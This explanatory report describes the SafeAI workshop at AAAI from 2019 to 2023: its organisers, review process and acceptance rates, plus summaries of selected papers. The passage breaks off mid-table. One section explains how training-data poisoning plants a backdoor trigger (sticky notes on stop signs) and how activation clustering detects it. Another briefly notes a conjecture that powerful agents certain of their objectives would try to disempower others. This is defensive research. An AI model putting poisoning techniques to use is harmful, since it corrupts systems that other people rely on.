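# The SafeAI Workshop at AAAI

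## What SafeAI was and how it selected papers

SafeAI, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was held five times from January 2019 to February 2023 at the annual AI conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its organisers wanted to bring together engineers of safety-critical systems such as cars, trains and aircraft, computer scientists who study how machine-learning models fail, and researchers who study whether AI systems pursue what people intend. Each workshop produced a volume of peer-reviewed papers that is free to read.

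### A workshop beside a conference

A large AI conference has a main programme of finished papers, which compete for a limited number of places. It also hosts workshops, each with one subject and its own organisers. AAAI had sixteen workshops in 2019, generally with 25 to 65 participants each and a separate registration fee. It had thirty-nine in 2022, according to AAAI's report on that year's workshops, by Aha, Alderucci and colleagues. The organisers write the call for papers, find the reviewers, choose the papers and decide the format, while AAAI supplies rooms and sets the dates. In its call for 2025 workshop proposals, AAAI recommended workshops for exploring new approaches, criticising existing ones and bridging the gaps between AI and other fields.

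Selection for SafeAI also differed from selection for AAAI's main programme. For 2019, the main programme required anonymous submissions and double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Its papers were due on 5 September 2018, authors replied to reviews in October, and decisions were due on 1 November, according to the timetable reproduced on the website of EAAI, a co-located symposium on AI education. SafeAI's deadline was four days later, on 5 November, and AAAI scheduled workshop decisions for 26 November, so SafeAI authors waited three weeks for an answer, compared with about eight in the main programme.

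### Three fields with little occasion to meet

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards in a system and showing that the remaining risks are acceptably low. Engineers who want to run a regional train without a driver, for example, must work out how its obstacle detector could fail, how often and with what consequences. They then write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the train is safe enough for its line. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when inputs are unusual, corrupted or chosen by an attacker. An image classifier that recognises a stop sign until somebody puts a few stickers on it lacks robustness. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. A cleaning robot can be robust but badly aligned if it earns a reward for every piece of rubbish it collects and learns to tip out the bin so that it can collect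 the same rubbish again.

These communities misunderstood each other more than they disagreed, largely because each had its own idea of evidence. Safety engineers work in or close to industry and have to satisfy standards and certifying authorities. Traditionally, one person specifies what a component should do and another checks that it does. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and often nobody can write that specification. In their 2020 call, the organisers of AISafety, SafeAI's sister workshop at the rival general conference IJCAI, similarly described the assumptions of traditional safety engineering as inadequate for systems that learn. Robustness researchers measured error rates on benchmark data and published at machine-learning conferences. Alignment researchers often reasoned about systems more general than any that then existed, so they had no accident records or benchmarks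 for them.

In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the organisers Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned the audience that it could probably criticise any of the day's papers harshly, since most authors would have missed some issue that mattered to another field. They asked for constructive discussion and called on the AI safety community to be "voraciously interdisciplinary". Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) repeated the warning in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

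### Scope

SafeAI's organisers listed eighteen topics in their 2019 call for papers. Several would have been familiar to safety engineers: continuous verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification meets the need), monitoring during operation, safety standards and certification, and experience from industrial processes, health care, cars, robotics and critical infrastructure. Others came from alignment research, such as reward hacking, negative side effects, corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check piece by piece). The list also included distributional shift (the gap between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use), legal liability and teaching. SafeAI used the same eighteen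 topics in its calls for 2020 and 2022.

Eight guiding questions stayed equally constant. They stood in the first call, and both Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, and Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, printed them in their prefaces to the proceedings. In paraphrase:

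1. How good are today's methods for ensuring the safety of AI and machine learning, and where are the gaps?
2. How should engineers build software architectures for AI that deserve trust?
3. What would bring AI systems closer to ethical standards?
4. What does safe interaction between people and machines require of safety engineering?
5. What can industry contribute from its own experience?
6. How can evaluators describe or rank AI systems by their risks and vulnerabilities?
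7. Where will sound technical visions and new paradigms for AI safety come from?
8. How do measures of capability and generality, and trade-offs with performance, bear on safety?

The questions exclude very little. A method for testing a pedestrian detector fits the first, fifth or sixth, and a thought experiment about a self-modifying agent fits the seventh or eighth. The questions were broad because the workshop aimed to bridge short-term and long-term concerns, but the balance between the fields depended on who submitted and who reviewed.

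### Organisers and reviewers

Five people started the workshop and edited its first volume, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019). They were Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute for digital systems; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge; Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool; José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València; and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace and defence company Lockheed Martin. Three more had joined by the second volume, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020): Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, John McDermid of the University of York, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale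 risks from technology.

Espinoza headed the list for the first three editions. Gabriel Pedroza, from Espinoza's former institute, CEA LIST, became first editor for the fourth, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022). Espinoza had moved to ECSEL JU, a partnership between the European Union and the electronics industry, but stayed on as an ordinary organiser that year. In 2023 Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University joined the team, Ó hÉigeartaigh left it, and Espinoza continued only as a reviewer.

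The programme committee, which reviewed submissions, was large for such a small meeting. In 2021 it had 55 members, including the eight organisers, for 44 submissions. Each paper received two or three reviews, so members reviewed about two papers each on average. Some members came from companies such as Renault, NVIDIA, Intel, IBM and the car supplier DENSO. Academic members included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading advocate of alignment research, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. Google DeepMind had a member, as did the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Partnership on AI, two organisations devoted to safe or responsible AI. By 2023 the committee had shifted somewhat towards the car industry. Those three organisations were no longer listed, although Russell remained, and BMW, Audi and the supplier Valeo had joined.

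### From submission to publication

Authors uploaded their manuscripts to EasyChair, a website for managing conference submissions. In 2019 they could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a position paper of two to four pages, or a talk proposal, which needed only a one-page abstract. For 2020 the organisers added position papers on the "AI Safety Landscape", an attempt, begun at AISafety the year before, to map the field's needs and state of the art. By 2022 position papers were four to six pages long.

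Two or three committee members then read each paper. The review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were, but authors did not know who reviewed their papers. Authors could choose to remove their names. AAAI did not require single-blind review, since a workshop on the analysis of emotion in language at the same 2019 conference required anonymous submissions. SafeML, a safety workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year, also required them.

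The committee accepted some submissions as full papers and others as talks or posters. Full papers were grouped into thematic sessions, where each presenter had about ten minutes. A discussant then critically reviewed all the papers in the session and joined the authors in a debate with the audience. Poster presenters had less time, and in 2021 each gave a two-minute pitch.

Hernández-Orallo sent the 2019 volume to CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings, on 2 January. It went online on 20 January, a week before the meeting and eleven weeks after the submission deadline.

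### Why CEUR-WS mattered

AAAI did not publish SafeAI's papers itself, so the workshop, like others in 2019, found its own outlet. Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, record that SafeAI published its papers with CEUR-WS, while a workshop on cyber security used the preprint server arXiv and one on dependable machine learning linked to its papers from its website. AAAI had previously published workshop papers in a series of technical reports, which it described as generally preliminary papers that "do not constitute formal publication". The computer science bibliography dblp lists workshop volumes in that series up to 2018, the year before SafeAI began. For the 2025 conference, AAAI told organisers that it no longer produces such reports and does not post workshop papers in its digital library.

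RWTH Aachen University hosts CEUR-WS, whose team does not formally assess the science but relies on each volume's editors to do so. The rules in force for SafeAI's first volume, *Publishing at CEUR-WS.org*, required open submission, peer review by a publicly named committee, and at least six papers. No paper could have appeared in an earlier workshop, conference or journal. The next version, *Publishing at CEUR-WS.org* (2019), kept these conditions and introduced the CC BY 4.0 licence, under which authors keep their copyright and anyone may reuse the text with credit. Both versions rule out online events, yet CEUR-WS published the volumes from SafeAI's virtual meetings in 2021 and 2022.

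Authors gained a permanent address for their papers and a place in the indexes. Each paper has its own entry in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*. Scopus, a commercial citation database, even has a record for a preface, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022).

In the 2022 call, the organisers described CEUR-WS as "archival" in the sense that nobody can remove a paper after publication, and they likened it to arXiv. The comparison holds for permanence and copyright, but less well for whether the same paper could still go to a conference, which would have worried authors most. Conferences commonly accept work that is already public as a preprint but reject work that has appeared in peer-reviewed proceedings, and CEUR-WS has a similar originality rule. Authors could therefore keep an accepted paper out of the volume. They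 would lose the citable record, but still have the reviews, the presentation and the debate, and could submit the paper elsewhere as unpublished work. On the *Submissions* page of SafeAI's website, the organisers also announced plans for a special issue of a journal. SafeML more simply allowed parallel submission. Today an opt-out would be hard to reconcile with the rules of CEUR-WS, which now require every accepted paper to appear in the volume.

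### How selective the workshop was

The 2020 figures come from Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*. The 2019 figures come from Barash and colleagues, the 2022 figures from Aha and colleagues, and the 2021 and 2023 figures from the prefaces to the proceedings.

| Edition | Place | Submissions | Full papers | Talks | Posters | Full-paper rate | Overall rate |
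|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Honolulu | 33 | 12 | – | 10 | 36% | 67% |
| 2020 | New York | 45 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 29% | 67% |
| 2021 | Online | 44 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 30% | 57% |
| 2022 | Online | 53 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 34% | 62% |
| 2023 | Washington, DC | 48 | 17 | – | 11 | 35% | 58% |
| All | | 223 | 73 | 6 | 59 | 33% | 62% |

The talks column excludes invited speakers. For 2019, Barash and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 39 per cent, but 12 papers out of 33 is 36 per cent.

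In 2020 the committee accepted 13 of 45 submissions as full papers, or 29 per cent. It also accepted two talks and fifteen posters, which brought the overall acceptance rate to 67 per cent. The 29 per cent figure probably understates the chances of a full-length manuscript a little, because the 45 submissions include position papers and one-page talk proposals, most of which were not submitted for a full-paper slot. Bang and colleagues do not count these separately.

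### The case against such a venue, and the case for it

Single-blind review can lead to bias, because a reviewer who recognises a famous laboratory may read its paper more generously than a stranger's. Making anonymity optional does little to help, since well-known authors have no reason to choose it. The SafeAI committee also reviewed work by the workshop's own organisers. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a poster in 2021, and Pedroza co-wrote a short presentation in 2023. There is no sign of favouritism in either case, but double-blind review would have reduced the concern.

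The high overall acceptance rate also makes "SafeAI 2020" on a CV harder to interpret, since it could mean one of thirteen full papers or one of fifteen posters. The transport workshop at AAAI-22 was stricter, accepting 23 of 71 submissions, or 32 per cent, about half of SafeAI's overall rate that year. Hiring and promotion committees in computer science generally give workshop papers much less credit than conference papers anyway, and some workshops openly took papers that conferences had rejected. In 2022, the organisers of AISafety invited papers rejected by the main IJCAI conference, optionally with their reviews. SafeAI's calls for 2019, 2020 and 2022 contain no such invitation, though a first deadline four days after AAAI's own decisions would have suited researchers whose papers AAAI had rejected.

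In return, authors got a decision within weeks, criticism from a discussant who had prepared for it, and a paper that others could find and cite. These benefits are easier to document than readership in other fields, and the claims about that readership come partly from interested parties. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that co-organised the first edition, credits such workshops with embedding safety in the wider field of AI in its notice *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). Some independent evidence suggests that news of the workshop also reached people working on system safety. Gleirscher (2018), writing from York's group for high-integrity systems, forwarded the first call for papers to a system safety mailing list in a message titled *CfP*, twelve days before the deadline.

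The argument from readership is strongest for work that main-conference reviewers have trouble judging. An assurance case for a braking system, for example, offers no new algorithm or improved benchmark score, and a reviewer trained in machine learning may not know what makes one good. SafeAI could send it to John McDermid's colleagues at York or to an engineer at Renault.

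## The first edition in 2019: backdoors, self-driving cars and machine ethics

The first SafeAI workshop took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, with talks, panels and posters. Keynote speakers opened the morning and afternoon sessions. Sandeep Neema described Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova spoke on "ethically bounded AI". Her main-conference paper with Nicholas Mattei, *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2019), covers the same subject.

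The workshop also had three invited talks. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain discussed robustness against deliberate attacks. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London presented reachability analysis, which determines whether a system controlled by a neural network can ever reach a given state, such as a collision. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI spoke on ethics and utility functions, and was the only one of the five speakers with a paper in the proceedings.

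The five sessions covered safe planning, new paradigms, automated driving, requirements and characteristics, and adversarial machine learning. The volume holds 22 papers: twelve full papers, nine posters and Eckersley's paper. Barash and colleagues report ten accepted posters, so one seems to have dropped out. The table groups the papers into strands. The author made the count from the contents list in dblp, counting each paper once by its main question.

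| Strand | Full papers | Posters | Invited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Robustness | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |
| Alignment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Other | – | 5 | – | 5 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 1 | 22 |

The full papers were divided fairly evenly among the workshop's three fields. Papers on other topics, such as encryption and comparisons of ethical principles, were posters. One full paper, a survey of AI characteristics, is hard to classify because it draws on all three fields. This report places it under alignment because most of the hazards it starts from come from the alignment literature.

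### Backdoors in the training data

According to CSER, the best paper award went to a team from IBM Research. Their paper was about backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. A company that trains an image classifier rarely collects all the pictures itself. It may pay crowd workers to label them or gather them from customers, and any of these people could tamper with the data. Suppose somebody adds photographs of stop signs with a sticky note on them, all labelled "speed limit". A network trained on this poisoned set still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes its tests, but it mistakes a stop sign with a sticky note for a speed limit sign. The attacker can then cause the error on a real road by putting a sticky note on a stop sign. Security researchers call the sticky note the backdoor's trigger.

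Earlier defences needed verified clean data, which many users do not have. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) aimed to detect backdoors without such data. They assumed an attacker who can alter some of the training examples and their labels but not the training process or the finished network.

Their method relies on the fact that the poisoned network puts a real speed limit sign and a doctored stop sign in the same class for different reasons. In one case it has picked up the features of a speed limit sign, in the other those of a stop sign plus a note. The difference should show in the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers that the network computes just before it settles on a class. The procedure has five steps:

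1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and sort them by class.
3. Within each class, reduce the activations to ten dimensions by independent component analysis, because distances between points become uninformative when there are very many dimensions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
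5. Judge whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step matters because k-means will split any class in two, poisoned or clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging the result. The first and simplest is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two clusters are. The third, exclusionary reclassification, takes more computing. The team removed a cluster, trained a new network on the rest, and used it to classify the removed examples. If most of them receive their original label, the cluster is legitimate. If most land in some other class, they are probably poison that the attacker took from that class. The team divided the number that received their original label by the number that landed in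 the other class, and treated a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In their experiments the ratio never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned clusters and never fell below 3.54 for clean ones.

The method separated poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly on all three datasets. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged examples that were poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

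| Data | Trigger and false label | Share poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Inverted pixels in a corner; labelled as the next digit | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| LISA, traffic signs | Sticky note on stop signs; labelled as speed limits | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | An odd signature on positive reviews; labelled as negative | 10% | 100% | 100% |

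Clustering the raw MNIST images instead of the activations gave an accuracy of only 58.6 per cent, so the method did depend on information from inside the network. The team also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether the method would mistake natural variety for poison, and accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent or above. To repair the network, they relabelled the poisoned digits correctly and continued the training. This took 14 passes through those examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train from scratch, and cut the error from about a third to at most 1.6 per cent in every class.

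The datasets were small and the attacks fairly crude. On the traffic signs, the team could not plant a working backdoor when it poisoned 10 per cent of the class or less. The headline figures also overstate how well the silhouette score worked, because the class of warning signs scored 0.09 both when poisoned and when clean, so no threshold could have separated the two.

IBM released the method in its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, and other researchers soon found its limits. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes it alongside a related clustering defence, and notes that poisoned and clean examples no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The method did worse still in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained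 Deep Learning Models* (2022), which tested it on backdoors that nobody had planted, patterns that happen to fool a network trained on ordinary data. Sets with and without such examples had overlapping silhouette scores, and many of the clean sets scored higher. Detecting these backdoors is harder than the problem Chen and colleagues had tried to solve, and the test relied on silhouette scores, which they had ranked below exclusionary reclassification. Still, a user who finds no suspicious cluster cannot conclude that the model has no backdoor.

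### Should a machine have a utility function?

A system can pursue the wrong goal even when nobody has tampered with its data. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that having a precise objective can itself be the problem. A utility function scores every possible outcome and so ranks all outcomes in a single order. Eckersley claimed that no such ranking is ethically acceptable once a system's decisions affect who lives and how well.

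The argument comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had shown that several conditions, each hard to reject, cannot all hold together. Eckersley used two of these theorems, and the simpler one has four conditions. To see them collide, start with a million people who all have a welfare of 100, where anything above zero is a life worth living. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

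1. *Dominance addition:* making everybody better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse. Raise the million to 101 and add a very large group at 1. The result is at least as good as the start.
2. *Inequality aversion:* if the worse-off group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size, at any level between the two groups, is at least as good as the unequal one. So everybody at 2 is at least as good as the mixture.
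3. *Egalitarian dominance:* of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. So everybody at 3 is better than everybody at 2.
4. *Quality:* there is some equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. Let the original million be that population. Then it is at least as good as everybody at 3.

The chain is back at its start, so the original million would have to be better than itself. A ranking cannot contain a circle, so every utility function must break at least one of the conditions. One that maximises total welfare breaks the quality condition and leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a very happy one. One that maximises average welfare breaks dominance addition, because adding people with decent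 but below-average lives lowers the average.

Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates medical care, should not use objective functions "in the strict mathematical sense". Learning the function from human feedback would not help, since the learned function would still rank all outcomes. He proposed building in uncertainty instead and worked out how much of it the theorems require.

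In one version, the system may declare two outcomes incomparable. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would together settle it. In the other version, the system holds a probability for each comparison, say 70 per cent that one outcome is better than another. Every consistent ranking violates at least one condition in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 1. In a circle of *n* steps, at least one condition therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated, which is 25 per cent in the example. The system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

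The theorems hold, but they support a weaker conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-like abilities). Even an uncertain system must eventually act or choose not to. If it weights each outcome's score under every candidate ranking by the probability of that ranking, and picks the outcome with the highest total, it has a utility function again. Eckersley recognized this and rejected such weighted averages, so his conclusion depends heavily on what rule the system uses to act instead, which he left largely open. Asking a person to decide doesn't resolve the conflicts, because, as he noted, people's own choices contain them too.

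The circle also requires populations of different sizes, so it doesn't arise for a program that divides a surgeon's time among a fixed list of patients. Eckersley answered that medical decisions affect lifespan and fertility, and that other goals, such as fairness or freedom, probably conflict in similar ways. Researchers had by then proved impossibility results for fairness, but for most other goals this remains a conjecture.

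Philosophers have responded to these theorems in other ways. Some accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley considered it irresponsible to build that into a machine while there is no agreement on it. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, had already identified vagueness about which population is better as a promising way to escape or soften the theorems, which is close to Eckersley's proposal. The philosopher Victor Moberger denies that such theorems support scepticism about morality, so the step from a contradiction to deep moral uncertainty needs a separate argument. *Utilitarianism* (2026), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects the comparisons themselves. It argues that policy should count people alive now and children who will actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. That would make the Repugnant Conclusion much less compelling,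 but it is less help to a health service deciding whether to fund fertility treatment, because the decision determines which children will be born.

Eckersley ended with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second looks doubtful, because an agent unsure which of five goals to pursue may still notice that more money, computers and control would serve all five.

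The paper grew out of a poster that Amanda Askell presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. Eckersley later revised the paper, restating the condition about adding suffering people and renumbering the steps of the probability proof. In the proceedings, Eckersley numbered the steps from zero, so the same bound appears as 1/(*n*+1). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites the paper as one of the early criticisms of the idea that a utility function can represent what people want.

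### How many situations must a self-driving car handle?

Eckersley himself observed that engineers of self-driving cars had little use for such dilemmas. They were still trying to list what a car might meet on the road. Engineers usually keep that list manageable by restricting where and when the car drives. They call the permitted conditions, such as dry roads in one suburb by daylight, its operational design domain. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) warned in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* that limiting the car to an area on a map is far from enough to solve the problem.

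The American road safety agency NHTSA described such domains by road type, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik drew on their work on a variety of vehicle projects to list those other constraints. They arranged the factors along four axes: the operating conditions, the objects and events that the car must detect and respond to, its own manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. The list includes the blue stop signs used in some countries, bouncing drink cans that may look like obstacles, sensors covered in smashed insects, and chairs that people in some places use to reserve parking spaces.

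The paper lists 8 operating conditions, 17 objects and events, 4 manoeuvres and 21 faults and limitations. Choosing one from each list gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 combinations, and Koopman and Fratrik hold that developers must in general deal with every one, either by making sure the car can cope with it or by excluding it from the domain. That figure is far too low, since the entries are broad headings and several problems can occur at once. If each of the 50 entries could independently be either normal or abnormal, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. A simulator running a thousand per second would need about 36,000 years to cover them.

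Developers also cannot dismiss rare situations, because one that a single car meets once in a hundred years will occur about 27 times a day in a fleet of a million. Testing only pairs of factors would be practical, as a list of 50 makes just 1,225 pairs, but it would miss dangers that arise from three factors together, such as low sun, a wet road and a worn tyre. Koopman and Fratrik described this as the next problem to solve. They expected their lists to be incomplete, and added that a car could handle every item on them and still be unsafe.

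They offered a starting point for a shared public list. In June 2019 they republished the part on operating conditions as a blog post, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, and asked what was missing. One reader suggested an assessment of malicious threats, which the full paper already covered under faults. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for engineers of autonomous systems, reproduces all eight of that part's headings and identifies infrastructure and communications as that part's distinctive additions. Elsewhere the short definition remained in use. Most of the work that the French transport ministry reviewed in DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022) still started from an engineering standard based on the American government's wording.

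Ryan and McDermid (2024), from York itself, raised a more basic objection in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* They pointed out that these descriptions rest on a human understanding of what varies and what matters, yet engineers use them to guide how they collect data for learning systems and test them. A network may respond to a texture or shadow that no engineer would think to list, so longer lists do not solve the problem. Current standards do not solve it either. Rabe (2026) finds that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, still has no explicit support for managing datasets, and that aviation's software standard has the same gap. The European aviation regulator has published 72 objectives for approving systems based on machine learning, but industries still lack a comprehensive shared solution.

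### Which characteristics of a system bear on safety?

While Koopman and Fratrik listed what surrounds a self-driving car, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed features of AI systems in general in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. They were responding to safety research that often studied one type of system, usually a learning agent that maximises a reward in separate time steps, and assumed that others would have similar problems. They wanted to show developers which design choices create a hazard and which avoid it. Two of the four authors, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were also among the workshop's organisers, and the paper was a candidate for its best paper award.

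The survey first sorts the characteristics already known to matter into three groups:

- *Internal characteristics* include whether people can interpret the system's goals and behaviour, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- *Effects of the environment on the system* include learning from feedback, access to its own code, reward or input channels, and whether an operator can interrupt or correct it.
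- *Effects of the system on the environment* depend on whether it has a body or other means of physical action, and on whether people rely on it to prevent harm, as in a power grid.

Eight further groups cover features whose importance was less certain: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. A digital assistant, one of the paper's recurring examples, illustrates several of them. Under integration, a developer would ask what outside data and services the assistant needs, and what happens when one of them fails. Anticipation concerns whether it can model other people's beliefs, which would make it more considerate but also better at deceiving them. Under modification, the developer has to consider that many assistants keep learning from their users, so the system people use next month may differ from the one that passed the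 tests. Motivation includes the question of who may give the assistant orders. Achievement covers what counts as success, which the user and the manufacturer may disagree about because the user wants help and the company wants revenue.

A developer can use a checklist like this to find neglected questions, but not to measure how much any feature adds to the risk. The authors ran no experiments and did not weight the features. Several features can also either reduce or increase risk. For example, a system with a model of its own abilities may know when to stop, or may work out how to change itself. The authors acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive and that they had not fully considered performance, autonomy and generality. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020) took up capability and generality. *Safety and Robustness*, a later overview from the European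 research network TAILOR, divides the field into seven groups and places characteristics of AI systems in the first, among the foundations.

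## The editions of 2020 to 2022: side effects, self-modifying agents and testing neural networks

SafeAI met in New York on 7 February 2020 and online on 8 February 2021. The 2022 edition, also online, ran for a day and a half from 28 February. The organisers kept the short talks, discussants and debates in all three years. In 2020 participants voted on five candidates for best paper and, according to SafeAI, two shared the award. One compared methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty, and the other used such estimates in the safety rules of a self-driving car. The 2022 award went to a paper on shielding, which stops a learning agent from taking actions that look unsafe.

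The table sorts the papers into the same four strands as in 2019, with full papers in brackets. The lists come from dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020*, the 2021 preface by Espinoza and colleagues, and dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*. Work on learning agents counts as safety engineering if it keeps an agent within given limits, and as alignment if it concerns what the agent should aim for.

| Strand | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
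|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | 8 (4) | 11 (4) | 9 (4) |
| Robustness | 5 (3) | 6 (4) | 8 (5) |
| Alignment | 4 (1) | 5 (4) | 3 (2) |
| Other | 7 (4) | 2 (1) | 6 (3) |
| All | 24 (12) | 24 (13) | 26 (14) |

The 2022 total includes two papers from special sessions. It leaves out four papers that appear in SafeAI's *Program* but not in dblp's list, perhaps because their authors kept them out of the volume. Safety engineering had the most papers in all three years, but it led by only one in 2022, and classifying a borderline title differently could reverse that. Alignment had been the largest strand in 2019 and never regained that place. Its best year was 2021, when all four papers in a session on autonomous agents were about alignment.

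### The AI Safety Landscape

According to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*, the AI Safety Landscape, the organisers' map of the field, began with a day of talks and discussions at AISafety in 2019, where McDermid was among the speakers. A second meeting took place at Bloomberg's offices the day before SafeAI 2020.

*AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) reported that participants wanted an interactive guide to the field's terms, methods and gaps, with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public. The guide might later feed into standards. Participants had not settled whether it should cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some AGI problems, such as value alignment, already had counterparts in existing systems, but others would appear only in much more powerful ones and so were less relevant to engineers and regulators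 in the near term. The draft categories also lacked policy and governance.

People from more than a dozen organisations offered to help, and the organisers planned to publish a specification within a couple of months. The visible results were more modest. SafeAI 2020 had one Landscape session with two papers, and the AISafety volume that CEUR Workshop Proceedings (2020) published in July lists another. Hernández-Orallo (2020) described the project in a two-page paper, *AI Safety Landscape*, at a conference on dependable systems. By February 2021 the project had become a consortium, CLAIS, which Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, invited participants to join. A directory entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), gives its purpose as developing an online knowledge base by consensus, which was roughly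 the plan in early 2020.

In one of the two papers in SafeAI's Landscape session, Burden and Hernández-Orallo offered a way to avoid the dispute over general intelligence. They treated generality, capability and control as matters of degree, so a map would not need a border between narrow and general systems. A chess program is highly capable but not at all general. An office assistant that writes letters, books travel and edits spreadsheets is more general, even if it does each job less well, and its owner can give it much or little control over its surroundings.

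### Penalising side effects

A designer who rewards a robot for fetching coffee will probably forget to mention the vase in its way. Listing everything the robot should leave alone would take forever, so researchers looked for a general substitute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) offered a reason to think that one might exist: people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. A designer could therefore penalise change itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined what can go wrong with such penalties, called impact regularizers. They wrote the agent's reward at time *t* as

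R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world and R_spec is the reward that the designer specified for the task. The designer has three more choices to make:

- The *baseline* bₜ is the state to compare with, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.
- The *deviation measure* d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline.
- The *penalty weight* λ, zero or more, sets how much that distance counts against the task.

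Lindner and colleagues used an example from earlier work to show how a baseline can be misleading. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break unless the agent lifts it to safety. To illustrate with numbers chosen here, suppose the agent earns 10 points for lifting the vase, λ is 1, and d is 1 at every step when the vase is not where it would have been without the agent.

| Step | Baseline: agent never acts | Agent keeps the vase safe | Agent puts it back |
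|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the belt | On a table, penalty 1 | On a table, penalty 1 |
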